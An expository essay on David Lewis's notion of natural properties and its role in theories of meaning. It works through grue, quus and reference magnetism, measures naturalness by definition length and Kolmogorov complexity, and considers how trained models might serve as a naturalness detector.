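# Simplicity in learned representations as a guide to Lewisian naturalness

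## What natural properties are and what a detector would have to do

In metaphysics, a natural property is one whose instances have something genuine in common, as opposed to an arbitrary grouping. A standard example is being electrically charged, in contrast to being electrically charged and not part of a fish. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) gave the term its present use in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and relied on it in his theories of similarity, laws of nature and meaning. Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis called the most natural properties perfectly natural and looked to fundamental physics for examples, such as charge and mass. He ranked other properties by how briefly they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones, with shorter definitions indicating greater naturalness.

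Lewis's preferred opposite of "natural" was "gerrymandered", and his use of the word has nothing to do with the contrast between nature and human artifice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, people who use the word in his sense hold that if one property is more natural than another, it would still have been so if human interests had been quite different or intelligent life had never existed. Sceptics reply that such rankings project human concerns onto the world. If Lewis was right, we still need a way to find out which of two properties is more natural. Machine learning may provide one, because programs that learn from data pick up some properties more readily than others, and that difference might track naturalness.

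### Green and grue, plus and quus

Two invented cases show what such a method would have to tell apart. Nelson Goodman devised one of them in 1954. An object is grue if it is green and observed before some future time t, or if it is blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We can reasonably conclude from these emeralds that all emeralds are green, but it would be foolish to conclude that all are grue, because we would then expect emeralds not observed before t to be blue. Green is more natural than grue, although a speaker who started with "grue" and a matching word for blue could define "green" with the same kind of clause about time.

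Saul Kripke's 1982 example uses an arithmetical function called quus. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, x quus y equals x + y when that sum is below 57, and equals 5 otherwise. So 20 quus 30 is 50, but 40 quus 30 is 5. Imagine a woman who has never worked out a sum as large as 57. She surely means addition by "plus", and ought to answer 70 when asked for 40 + 30. It is hard to say what makes this so, because all her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus.

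Rivals like grue and quus are abundant. *Crash Course on Naturalness* (Sider 2024) attributes to Lewis the view that for any set of possible individuals, there is a property that all and only its members have. Lewis himself remarked that properties carve reality at the joints "and everywhere else as well", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*. Twenty possible acts, for example, form 2^20 sets, or 1,048,576, so there are at least that many properties that could sort them. If speakers have firmly settled whether a word applies to fifteen of the twenty, there are still 2^5, or 32, ways to sort the other five, all consistent with everything the speakers have done. Because there are infinitely many possible acts, infinitely many properties fit any finite record of use.

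### Use and eligibility

Hilary Putnam built an argument on this abundance in the late 1970s, which Sider sets out in steps. It starts from a simple account of meaning. Speakers accept certain sentences that constrain what their words mean, and any assignment of things and properties to words that makes those sentences true is a correct interpretation. The speakers also have beliefs about physics. If these beliefs and the constraining sentences are consistent together, some structure of mathematical objects makes them all true. Suppose that this structure contains as many objects as there are physical things. Each mathematical object can then be paired with a different physical thing, with none left over, and each predicate can be reinterpreted to apply to the physical partners of the mathematical objects it applied to before. Every sentence that was true of the structure is now true of the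 physical things, because the exchange preserves the pattern of inclusion and overlap among the sets. The speakers' physics is therefore true on a correct interpretation, given only that the sentences are consistent and the structure is the right size.

Putnam used this result against realism, the view that the truth about the world is independent of our theories. Lewis thought the result absurd and blamed the account of meaning. The exchange works only because a predicate may stand for any set of physical things, however scattered, so Lewis also required a correct interpretation to assign reasonably natural properties to predicates. According to the University of Manchester's *letter of the month september 2018* (2018), he credited this idea to Gary Merrill, who had recommended it to Putnam's opponents in 1980 without endorsing it himself.

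The resulting theory scores each possible interpretation of a language on use and eligibility. An interpretation scores well on use if it makes true the sentences that speakers are firmly disposed to assert. It scores well on eligibility if the properties it assigns to words are natural ones. A property's eligibility is how well suited it is to be what a word means, apart from how anyone uses the word. The correct interpretation has the best overall balance of the two. Philosophers call views of this kind reference magnetism. Green and grue tie on use, as do plus and quus for the woman who has only done small sums, and eligibility breaks both ties. If two interpretations score equally overall, or perhaps nearly equally, the meaning of the language is to that extent indeterminate.

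The theory must also determine what ordinary value words mean. Suppose that every act people have so far called "cruel" caused needless suffering and was done by someone callous about that suffering, and that every act they declined to call cruel had neither feature. At least three properties fit this record: causing needless suffering, being callous about the suffering one causes, and the combination of both. Now consider a farmer who keeps hens in conditions that hurt them for no benefit, sincerely believing that hens feel nothing, and a surgeon who is callous about pain that the operation makes unavoidable. If "cruel" means causing needless suffering, the farmer's conduct is cruel and the surgeon's is not. If it means callousness, the verdicts switch. If it means the combination, neither is cruel. A fourth candidate, which matches the combination until t and switches to wasting money afterwards,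 also fits the record, but eligibility easily rules it out. The theory gives a determinate answer among the other three only if one is sufficiently more natural than the others, and it is not obvious which that would be.

### Whether Lewis held the theory

In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz (2006) argues that Lewis never believed any of this. Lewis had largely completed his account of language before he took up naturalness around 1983, and that account starts from conventions about whole sentences. People in a community try to utter "it's raining" only when it is raining, and they expect others to do the same. Their intentions and expectations depend on the contents of their minds, and Lewis tied those contents to the typical causes and effects of mental states. Naturalness plays only two small roles in this account. It settles the meaning of sentences too long for anyone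 to use, and it helps to exclude bizarre interpretations of people's minds, such as that a diner who orders mushroom soup wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when unobserved. On this reading, Lewis was repairing someone else's account of meaning on its own terms when he answered Putnam, and he said at the time that it would be better to start with thought and go on to language.

Schwarz also objects to the theory itself, whoever held it. Suppose someone introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If eligibility can outweigh use, "poiu" might mean only "member of the Bush administration" without anyone knowing it, including the person who introduced the word. Schwarz thinks a theory that grounds meaning in what speakers intend and expect can't allow such hidden meanings. Some words may stand for the most natural class that contains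 certain examples ("fish" is the usual candidate), but he thinks competent speakers already understand those words that way. If Schwarz is right, discovering that one candidate meaning of "cruel" is more natural than the others would reveal what the word means only if speakers already meant it to follow the natural division.

Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, agrees that "use plus naturalness" was not Lewis's theory, as Sider also says in a note. But he finds an indirect link between naturalness and meaning in Lewis. Someone who has seen many emeralds, all of them green, says "All emeralds are green". Her evidence makes it reasonable to believe that all emeralds are green, but not that they are all grue. A good interpretation does not attribute unreasonable beliefs to her without reason, so it credits her with the belief about green. What speakers believe,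 in turn, determines which conventions they are following. Naturalness thus affects which beliefs are reasonable, and so what people believe and what their sentences mean.

Weatherson thinks use plus naturalness is still a useful rule of thumb, although it does not rule out wholesale reinterpretation. One can devise an interpretation on which "The beer is in the fridge" is a truth about a mathematical structure and every word stands for something very natural, but that interpretation does not explain why the hearer walks to the fridge. The rule does well in narrower inquiries, which assume that people speak something close to English and ask what a single predicate means. The question about "cruel" is one of these, so the rule may be usable there even if it fails as a general theory of meaning.

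Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* states a weaker thesis that survives the dispute and assumes no theory of what meaning consists in: other things being equal, the more natural a property is, the easier it is to refer to. They explain "easy" by comparing properties to regions of a target. A community refers to a property that is like the bullseye only if many details of its use of a word are exactly right, but it can refer to one that is like a large region despite a good deal of variation in use. As a first approximation, one could measure ease by counting the possible worlds in which somebody refers to the property. There are infinitely many such worlds, so Dorr and Hawthorne instead use a measure over physically possible worlds, of the kind that physicists already use. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, if there are any,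 are far more likely to have a word for triangles than a word for figures with three to five sides, none more than one and a half times as long as any other.

This is a claim about tendencies, so it does not settle what any single word means. It does give some reason to expect that a word whose past use fits two properties equally well stands for the more natural one. But having a mass of exactly 4.183748 grams may be perfectly natural, as Dorr and Hawthorne point out, and still be very hard to refer to, because countless neighbouring properties are just as natural and fit anyone's use about as well. How much more natural a property is than its competitors is therefore more informative than its absolute rank. For "cruel", too, one would need to know how much the candidates differ in naturalness.

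### One word for several rankings

Lewis expected naturalness to explain more than ease of reference. Dorr and Hawthorne list eleven claims he made about naturalness, and they discuss its link with induction separately because he left few clues about the form that link should take. Five of these roles matter most here.

| Role | What Lewis's picture implies |
|---|---|
| Similarity | The more natural a property is, the more it makes for similarity among the things that share it |
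| Laws | The laws of nature follow from something one can state simply in terms of perfectly natural properties |
| Induction | Observed cases support generalisations about green things better than generalisations about grue things |
| Reference | The more natural a property is, the more easily people refer to it |
| Supervenience | No two possible worlds differ in any way unless they differ in which things have which perfectly natural properties |

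A single ranking may not be able to fill all five roles. Among any three objects that are extremely unlike one another, at least two will either both have a given property, such as being green, or both lack it. So either the property or its negation has two extremely dissimilar instances. If natural properties make for similarity, then a property and its negation are never both even moderately natural. But ranking by length of definition would put them close together, since "not" adds a single symbol. So would ranking by ease of reference, because anyone who can refer to a property can easily refer to its negation.

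Supervenience and reference also seem to require different properties, because the properties that are easiest to refer to are probably too few to fix everything else about the world. Weatherson argues that the properties that play the metaphysical roles similarly differ from those that guide induction. People generalise readily about colours, although colours play no central part in the laws of nature. Being an electron is highly natural, but finding that some electrons have a certain mass gives someone reason to think that all do only if they already know that electrons form a natural class. He concludes that the naturalness that matters for Lewis's account of meaning is the kind that guides induction. Dorr and Hawthorne reply that his argument depends on too simple a link between naturalness and induction. They present the other doubts to show where a reasonable person could have them,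 without endorsing them.

A single ranking may turn out to fill every role. Until someone shows that it does, anyone who proposes to measure naturalness has to say which ranking they are trying to measure, because the same result can count for or against the method. For example, a method that gave green and not-green nearly equal scores would succeed if the goal was to rank properties by length of definition, but fail if it was to rank them by similarity.

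### Trained models and the detector

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and computes an output, such as the label "emerald" or a guess at the next word. Training fixes the settings, so nobody has to write down a rule for recognising emeralds. A program runs the model on many examples, measures the error in its outputs, changes each setting slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the cycle many times.

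The model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, between input and output. The activations that an input produces are the model's representation of that input. If the representation of a photograph is a list of a thousand numbers, it can be pictured as a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A feature is a property of inputs that the model encodes in its representation, often as a direction in this space. If greenness is encoded this way, greener photographs lie further along that direction.

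The examples used to train a model do not settle which property it learns, just as the use of a word does not settle which property the word refers to. Photographs taken before t cannot separate green from grue, so many settings of a model's parameters would fit them equally well but disagree about later photographs. If training reliably arrives at settings that classify later photographs by green rather than grue, something about trained models distinguishes the two properties, and one can try to measure it.

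A detector takes a set of candidate properties, each specified well enough to mark which cases have it, and one or more trained models. It outputs which candidate is more natural, or reports that they are too close to call. For "cruel", the candidates would be needless suffering, callousness and the combination of the two, each with its own labels on a large set of described acts, and the models might be trained on text. The result has to concern naturalness, which does not depend on anyone's interests. This is a demanding condition because people write constantly about green things and almost never about grue ones. A model trained on their writing may represent green more simply only because its data came from people who already sorted things that way.

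The three main proposals for what a detector should measure are description length, compression and convergence. Description length is the number of bits it takes to specify a property in a given code or programming language, and it is the closest of the three to Lewis's own definition-based measure. Compression is how much a trained model's representation shortens a record of which inputs have the property. It bears most directly on induction, since a property whose record is short given the representation should take few labelled examples to learn. Convergence is similarity between the representations of separately trained models, and a detector based on it would favour properties that many such models encode despite differences in their design and data. It most resembles ease of reference, which in Dorr and Hawthorne's sense depends on how wide a range of possible thinkers would arrive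 at the same property.

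## Naturalness as length of definition

In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis ranks properties by the length and complexity of their definitions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a definition here is an expression in a formal language whose only simple predicates stand for perfectly natural properties. The language also has logical vocabulary, such as "and", "not" and "some", for building complex predicates from simple ones. A property's definitional length is the length of the shortest expression that stands for it.

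These definitions only have to apply to the right things in every possible world. Unlike dictionary definitions, they do not have to match anyone's understanding of a word, and nobody needs to know them. A definition of "kangaroo" in terms of charge, mass and distance could run to thousands of pages and still succeed, as long as it applied to all and only the kangaroos in each world.

### Counting predicates

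Suppose that adjacency and charge are both perfectly natural. Let Axy mean that x is adjacent to y, and let Cx mean that x is charged. An object x is adjacent to something charged if x is adjacent to some y and y is charged, or in symbols, ∃y(Axy ∧ Cy). This definition contains two predicate occurrences, one of A and one of C. Now consider the property of being adjacent to an uncharged thing that is adjacent to something charged. Its obvious definition contains four occurrences, two of A and two of C, so this property is less natural.

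The result depends on which properties are primitive. Call an uncharged object "fringe" if it is adjacent to something charged, and "remote" if it is not. Suppose that the perfectly natural properties are adjacency, being fringe (F) and being remote (R), but not charge. Charge is then defined as being neither fringe nor remote, and the lengths of the definitions change.

| Property of x | Defined from A and C | Count | Defined from A, F and R | Count |
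|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent to something charged | ∃y(Axy ∧ Cy) | 2 | ∃y(Axy ∧ ¬Fy ∧ ¬Ry) | 3 |
| Adjacent to an uncharged thing that is adjacent to something charged | ∃y(Axy ∧ ¬Cy ∧ ∃z(Ayz ∧ Cz)) | 4 | ∃y(Axy ∧ Fy) | 2 |

The two languages can express the same properties, and the two formulas in each row apply to the same objects. Someone who had only the formulas could not tell which ranking was correct. Green and grue are symmetrical in the same way, since each has a short definition in a language that takes it as primitive. Lewis's measure breaks the symmetry only because he thinks the world itself determines which properties are perfectly natural.

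Lewis had already needed a privileged language for his theory of laws. He thought the laws of nature belong to the system of truths that best combines simplicity with strength. But suppose we introduce a predicate F that applies to a thing if and only if a physical theory T is true. The sentence "something is F" then contains all the information in T and could hardly be simpler. Lewis blocked this trick by requiring that we compare systems in a language whose predicates stand for perfectly natural properties.

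Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, argues that the same requirement explains why naturalness should matter to meaning. An interpretation of a language is itself a theory, with roughly one axiom for each word. If we write the theory in the privileged language, the axiom for a word is about as long as the definition of the property the word stands for. The simplest interpretation is therefore the one whose definitions have the smallest total length. In Williams's toy version, a property's score is the number of connectives in its definition. If positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each scores 0 and the property of having both scores 1. An interpretation is more eligible when the scores of everything it assigns to words add up to less.

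### Sider's extension to logic

Lewis applied naturalness to properties and relations, but his definitions also contain words like "some" and "and". Sider (2011), in *Writing the Book of the World*, extends the idea to expressions of every grammatical kind. He invents a quantifier, "there schmexists", to show that logical words can be gerrymandered too. There schmexists an F if some predicate in some sentence of his book expresses the property of being F. He thinks "schmexists" is to "exists" as "grue" is to "green". He uses "structural" to mean perfectly natural in this wider sense, and a fundamental language is one in which every expression is structural. One notion is "definitionally more structural" than another if its definition in a fundamental language is shorter.

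Sider connects ordinary language to the fundamental one by what he calls a metaphysical semantics, which states entirely in structural terms when sentences are true or, in some cases, appropriate to assert. It has to help explain how people use their language, but speakers need not recognise the conditions it gives. One of his toy examples takes electrons, protons, neutrons, nuclei, orbiting and parthood as fundamental. A fusion of some things is the whole they make up. A hydrogen atom is then a fusion of an electron and a proton, where the electron orbits the proton. A helium atom is a fusion of two electrons and a nucleus, where the electrons orbit the nucleus and the nucleus is a fusion of two protons and two neutrons. If we treat "is a fusion of" as a single predicate, hydrogen takes four predicate occurrences and helium takes eleven.

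The example changes if there are no composite objects, as some metaphysicians believe. Then no fundamental object is a hydrogen atom, so a definition of the predicate would apply to nothing. Sider instead gives a condition for the whole sentence "There exists a hydrogen atom", which is true if an electron orbits a proton. On this view, the condition for a sentence about atoms can have a definite length even though the property of being a hydrogen atom has none, so we would have to derive a ranking of properties from the sentences somehow.

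Sider does not think length is enough for comparing ordinary properties, and he suggests several other criteria that might count. One is how disjunctive a definition is. We could rewrite every definition as a series of alternatives joined by "or", and penalise it more for having many alternatives than for having long ones. Another is lawlikeness, the degree to which a notion appears in simple and strong generalisations. Green is more lawlike than grue, but because of predicates like Lewis's F, lawlikeness is only informative among notions that already have fairly short definitions. A notion's role in causal or probabilistic explanations in sciences like biology might also count, as might its importance to us. For example, Sider says that Martians with no interest in human affairs would miss less by lacking economics than by lacking physics or chemistry.

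Sider admits that he does not know how to combine these elements into a definition, and some of them change what is being measured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*, factors like lawlikeness would apparently make it contingent which of two properties is more natural, whereas most people who use the notion think such rankings hold necessarily. Importance to us fits even less well, because naturalness is supposed not to depend on anyone's interests. Sider can accept a little subjectivity here because his absolute notion of structure remains objective. But a detector that rewarded properties for being useful to people would not be detecting naturalness in Lewis's sense.

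### Infinite definitions

In *Sparseness, Immanence, and Naturalness*, Sider (1995) raised an influential worry about measuring naturalness by length of definition. Green things can differ without limit in their microscopic details. If the only way to define "green" from physics is to list every possible microscopic arrangement that makes a thing green, the definition is infinitely long. The definition of "grue" is then also infinitely long. It contains more clauses, but adding clauses to an infinite list need not make the list any larger. Green and grue therefore come out equally natural, which makes length of definition not much use as a measure of naturalness.

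Sider later replied that a list of arrangements need not be the shortest definition. Kangaroos can vary continuously in length, so there are infinitely many exact physical specifications of a kangaroo. But there may also be a finite definition of the form "x has some property that plays role R", where R describes what being a kangaroo involves. "Green" might similarly mean having some surface property that causes a thing to reflect mostly light of certain wavelengths. If the definitions of "green", "blue" and "observed before t" have finite lengths g, b and o, the obvious definition of "grue" is about g + b + 2o long, so "green" again has the shorter definition.

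The reply requires both a language that can quantify over properties and finite definitions of the roles, including any causal notions in them. Sider is optimistic because definitions can build on one another, with a first batch of definable properties used to define a second, and so on. He adds that quantification over properties need not be fundamental, because sets could stand in for properties. These are reasons to expect that finite definitions of interesting properties exist, but he does not give one for "kangaroo" or "green".

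A ranking of properties by length of definition can depend heavily on the choice of primitives, even for mass, a quantity that physicists understand very well. Lewis often seems to assume that exact masses, such as having a mass of 3.12 grams, are perfectly natural. If these are the only primitives concerned with mass, "has a mass between 3 and 4 grams" and "has a mass between 3 and 4 grams or between 17 and 18 grams" must both be defined by infinite lists of alternatives. The two then rank as equally natural, even though the second is plainly more gerrymandered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Hawthorne sees two good solutions. One is to count relations such as "z is as massive as x and y put together" as perfectly natural. The other is to keep exact masses as the primitives and give up ranking properties by length of definition.

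### The choice of logical vocabulary

The worked example counted occurrences of A and C but ignored the logical words, so a property's score can be lowered by using more logical words in its definition. Suppose that nothing is adjacent to itself. The property that scored four can then be defined by saying that x is adjacent to y, that y is adjacent to z, and that, of y and z, only z is charged. The last clause can be written as ∀w((w = y ∨ w = z) → (Cw ↔ w = z)), where C occurs only once. The same device reduces the two occurrences of A to one. The property now scores two, the same as being adjacent to something charged, although its formula is much harder to read. A sensible count therefore has to include logical words.

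Once logical words count toward the length of a definition, it matters which of them are basic. Suppose that having positive charge (p) and having a mass of one gram (q) are both perfectly natural. In a language with "and" and "not", having both takes one connective, and not having both takes two. Now consider a language whose only connective is the Sheffer stroke, where "p | q" means "not both p and q". Every other connective can be defined from it. Not having both now takes one stroke, but having both takes three, because it has to be written "(p | q) | (p | q)". The ranking of the two properties has reversed, although the physical primitives are the same.

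The vocabulary of parts and wholes raises the same problem. We can define "x overlaps y" as "something is part of both x and y", which uses "part" twice. We can also define "x is part of y" as "everything that overlaps x overlaps y", which uses "overlaps" twice. Whichever relation we begin with gets the better score.

Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, suggests that choices between connectives, or between parthood and overlap, may be deeply conventional, like driving on the left or the right, as long as they don't affect the truth conditions of whole sentences. That may be acceptable in a theory of meaning, where the truth conditions of sentences matter most, but it is more awkward for someone who wants an objective ranking of properties. Sider's extension of structure to logic gives them an answer in principle, because it implies that there is a fact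 about which logical words belong in the fundamental language. But it is hard to see what evidence could show whether that language contains "and" and "not" or the Sheffer stroke, so a comparison of lengths that comes down to one or two connectives should probably count as a tie.

### Properties with the same instances in every world

Lewis held that properties with the same instances in every possible world are identical. On this view, being charged is the same property as being either charged and green or charged and not green, so charge is partly definable from green. The same argument shows that every property is partly definable from every other. If a property were less natural than any property from which it is partly definable, charge and green would each be less natural than the other.

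Lewis's measure survives this because it depends only on the shortest definition in a language whose primitives have already been fixed. If C is a primitive, "charged" has a definition with one predicate occurrence. It also has a definition with four, "charged and green, or charged and not green", but the longer one doesn't affect the result. However, we can't find the primitives by looking for properties that have no definition in terms of others, because there aren't any.

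One could instead distinguish properties more finely, so that "charged" and "charged and green, or charged and not green" express different properties. We would then need a theory of when two definitions define the same property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most popular such theory is that properties are structured like sentences. The obvious way of stating this theory in standard higher-order logic leads to a contradiction, the Russell–Myhill paradox. Consistent alternatives exist, but a measure that depended on one of them would be no more secure than that alternative.

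The measure also requires properties to have definitions. G. E. Moore thought that two acts could not differ morally without differing physically, but that moral properties have no physical definition. If he was right, a moral property such as goodness either is perfectly natural, which gives it the best possible score, or has no score. A dispute in metaethics could therefore move a moral property from one end of the ranking to the other.

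### An arithmetical rival

In *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007), Williams raises a different objection, which applies even if every ordinary property has a finite definition. He argues that if the world is complex enough and our language simple enough, the theory can assign our words the wrong referents by selecting an interpretation on which they are about numbers.

A standard construction in logic shows how such an interpretation could work. We start with the sentences that speakers firmly accept, and suppose that they form a consistent theory whose axioms a computer program could list. We then add infinitely many new names, c₁, c₂ and so on, and number all the sentences of the enlarged language. Taking these sentences in order, we accept each one that is consistent with everything accepted so far, and otherwise accept its negation. Whenever we accept a sentence of the form "something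 is F", we also pick an unused name and accept that it stands for an F. At the end of this infinite process, we have accepted either each sentence or its negation.

Let each new name stand for its own number, except that names of the same thing share one. Let "kangaroo" apply to the number 12 if "c₁₂ is a kangaroo" is on the list, and likewise for every other predicate. Everything that speakers accept is true on this interpretation. Because each sentence has a number, and consistency depends only on which strings of symbols follow from which, we can define in arithmetic which sentences are on the list.

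The definition of the new meaning of "kangaroo" differs from that of "shoe" only in the code number it contains for the word. Its length depends on the length of the construction and the axioms, not on the physics of kangaroos. A definition of real kangaroos from particle physics may be enormously long. If a typical physical definition takes a million symbols and an arithmetical one takes a hundred thousand, the arithmetical interpretation does better on every ordinary word. It also fits the accepted sentences perfectly.

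The construction needs numbers, or something with the same structure, to be definable in the privileged language. Sider's reply to the worry about infinite definitions needs quantification over properties or sets, and a language with enough sets can define the numbers. So even if a defender of the measure tries to exclude numbers, the resources that give "green" a finite definition may still be enough to construct the arithmetical rival.

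Lewis's considered account of meaning handles the rival interpretation better than the simple theory of use plus eligibility does. On that interpretation, "the beer is in the fridge" expresses an arithmetical truth, which holds in every possible world, so the sentence would be true even if someone had drunk the beer. Lewis begins with conventions about whole sentences, and these exclude an interpretation on which every sentence is true or false whatever happens. This protects the theory of meaning but doesn't change the naturalness ranking, on which a strange property of numbers is still more natural than being a kangaroo. Anyone who uses the measure must either accept that result or restrict the comparison to candidates that are already plausible.

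### Williams's three repairs

In his 2011 paper, Williams assumes that Lewis's original proposal fails and considers three replacements, the most direct of which he calls macronaturalism. Lewis expected to find the perfectly natural properties in microphysics, but one might expect them wherever there are laws, causes and objective similarities, including in geology and biology. Everyday words could then be defined using predicates much closer to their subject. "Kangaroo" might need only a few biological predicates, which would remove the advantage of the arithmetical interpretation.

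This repair changes the whole picture of fundamental reality to help a theory of language. Followers of Lewis usually think that perfectly natural properties can vary independently of one another, so if biological properties are among them, two things could presumably be physically identical but biologically different. Biological kinds also have vague boundaries, so making them fundamental might make the world itself vague. The repair also risks circularity, because if psychology supplies perfectly natural properties, perhaps the study of meaning does as well, and reference would then be part of what explains reference. Even with all these additions, Williams thinks it is unclear how to define words for artefacts, or thick ethical words such as "cruel", which describe and evaluate at the same time.

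Comparative naturalism gives up definitions and takes "more natural than" as basic. This suits the examples that motivate the notion, such as green being more natural than grue, which most of us are surer of than anything at the level of quarks. But Lewis also used perfectly natural properties to explain other things, such as what makes two things exact duplicates, and those explanations would need replacing. Comparing properties may also not be enough to compare interpretations. Williams imagines a language with three predicates and three candidate interpretations.

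| Word | Most natural candidate | Next | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A's | B's | C's |
| "tree" | B's | C's | A's |
| "human" | C's | A's | B's |

Interpretation A is more natural than B on two words out of three, B is more natural than C on two out of three, and C is more natural than A on two out of three. Definition lengths would let us compare the interpretations overall, because we could add them up, but a bare ranking gives us nothing to add up. The problem is less severe if we ask about one word and hold the rest of the language fixed. Even then, a bare ranking does not show how much more natural one candidate is than another, which we need to know to weigh naturalness against use.

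Williams's remaining proposal, parochial eligibility, measures the length of definitions in a different language, such as English. Everyday properties would then have very short definitions, and the arithmetical rival would lose. But the choice of English over French or Mandarin looks arbitrary. English also contains words like "refers" and "true", so the theory would explain reference partly in terms of reference. The theory also makes false predictions. If French speakers apply "vert" to a range of colours slightly bluer than the range English speakers call green, "vert" presumably stands for the bluer range. A theory that favours properties with short English names would pull the reference of "vert" towards green. It would also do badly at interpreting aliens whose surroundings contain nothing we have words for.

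Parochial eligibility gives hardly any answer for "cruel", because the shortest English definition of cruelty is "cruel" itself. More importantly, it cuts the connection between eligibility and naturalness. Length in English reflects what English speakers have found worth naming, and a detector could measure it accurately without showing anything about which properties are natural.

### What a detector would need

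To apply Lewis's own measure, a detector would need the list of perfectly natural properties and a definition of each candidate in terms of them. Physicists do not have a final theory, so nobody can supply the full list. The definitions are even harder to supply. Sider considers it hopeless to try to write out a metaphysical semantics for any sizeable part of a natural language. He thinks philosophers can reasonably aim only for toy versions like the one for hydrogen, which may persuade us that a real definition exists but do not show how long it is.

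Having one definition of a property would not be enough either, because the measure depends on the length of the shortest. A known definition sets only an upper limit on that length, since a shorter one may exist. No general procedure can reliably find the shortest definition, because no procedure can decide in every case whether two formulas of first-order logic are equivalent.

Some comparisons are possible without full definitions. If the shortest definition of "grue" includes a definition of "green", green is more natural than grue whatever the primitives are. The same reasoning suggests that "causes needless suffering and is callous about it" is less natural than "causes needless suffering" or "is callous about the suffering one causes", since its obvious definition contains both of the others. This is only a presumption, because the combination might have a shorter definition that does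 not include definitions of its parts.

We can't use such a shortcut to compare needless suffering with callousness. Both definitions mention suffering, but the definition of needless suffering also needs an account of benefit, and the definition of callousness needs an account of a person's attitudes. A philosopher who thinks that conscious experiences are perfectly natural will have a short definition of suffering, while one who thinks that everything is physical will need a very long one. Because both definitions include suffering, this disagreement may not affect the comparison, which would then depend on how hard it is to define benefit and the relevant attitudes, neither of which anyone has defined in physical terms.

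A practical detector therefore has to use substitutes. It could replace the perfectly natural primitives with the basic instructions of a programming language, and the search for a definition with a search for a short program, as in Kolmogorov complexity. We can at least put an upper bound on the length of the shortest program, but how that length relates to naturalness depends on how closely the instructions correspond to the primitives Lewis had in mind.

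## Description length and the choice of language

The usual measure of program length is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. It applies to strings of 0s and 1s. It also requires a universal machine, which is a computer that can do anything any other computer can do if we give it a suitable program. The complexity of a string x on a universal machine U is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U output x:

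K_U(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter program. To apply the measure to a property, we can number a set of cases and write 1 for each case that has the property and 0 for each that doesn't. No algorithm can compute K_U(x) for every x. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) describes a computable substitute, which searches for a fixed time and keeps the shortest program found.

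Few real records are so tidy that a short program reproduces them exactly. Two-part minimum description length allows for exceptions by adding two costs:

L(H) + L(D | H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to specify the data D to someone who already knows H. Suppose a 50-bit rule gets 990 of 1,000 cases right. Stating the number of exceptions takes about 10 bits and identifying them takes about 78 more, so the total is 138. A 200-bit rule with no exceptions takes 210 bits, including the 10 that state the number of exceptions, so the 50-bit rule has the lower total. With ten times as many cases and the same error rate, identifying the exceptions to the 50-bit rule takes more than 800 bits, and the 200-bit rule has the lower total.

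"All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit every emerald observed before t equally well. The second term is therefore the same for both, and the comparison depends entirely on L(H). In Neth's Python analogy, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones takes six, because it needs a counter. Neth points out that whether "grue" is similarly longer than "green" depends on which operations the language treats as basic. On what he calls a "gruesome" universal machine, the string that switches has the shorter program.

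### The invariance theorem

The standard reassurance is that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. If U and V are both universal, U can run any program written for V once we give it an interpreter, which is a program that makes U behave like V. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, states the result as an inequality:

K_U(x) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(x)

K_U(V) is the length of the shortest interpreter for V on U, and K_V(U) is the length of the shortest interpreter for U on V. By the invariance theorem, K_U and K_V differ by at most c bits on any string, where c is the larger of these two lengths.

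Rankings can change between U and V even when each description length differs by at most c bits. Suppose that a is d bits shorter than b on U. On V, a may be up to c bits longer than on U, and b may be up to c bits shorter. So a is certain to remain shorter than b only if d is greater than 2c.

| Length of a on U | Length of b on U | Gap | Worst case on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 450 | 150 | a takes 400, b takes 350: the ranking reverses |
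| 300 | 500 | 200 | both take 400: a tie |
| 300 | 520 | 220 | a takes 400, b takes 420: the ranking survives |

One hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, and an interpreter for a real programming language is far longer. The definitions of the properties we most want to compare may differ in length by much less than the length of such an interpreter. If callousness took 40 bits more to define than needless suffering in one language, we could not infer from the theorem which would have the shorter definition in another.

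The theorem also assumes that we choose the machines first. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that if we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer strings, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero. But if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the difference can be anything we like. Müller gives an extreme example. Let s be the results of a million coin tosses, and let N be an ordinary machine on which s needs about a million bits. Now let B be a machine that outputs s if its input is 0, and that runs the rest of any input beginning with 1 as a program for N. B is universal, and every program for N runs on it with one extra bit, but the complexity of s on B is only 1 bit.

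The choice of machine can also make a simple string complex. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine designed to produce rows of zeros much less often than other strings. On that machine, a row of zeros is more complex than any other string of the same length.

### Green, grue and bleen

Goodman's example has the same structure. Let T mean "observed before t". Call a thing grue if it is green and T, or blue and not T, and call it bleen if it is blue and T, or green and not T. We can then define either pair of words, green and blue or grue and bleen, in terms of the other.

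| Word | In terms of green and blue | In terms of grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| green | green | (grue and T) or (bleen and not T) |
| blue | blue | (bleen and T) or (grue and not T) |
| grue | (green and T) or (blue and not T) | grue |
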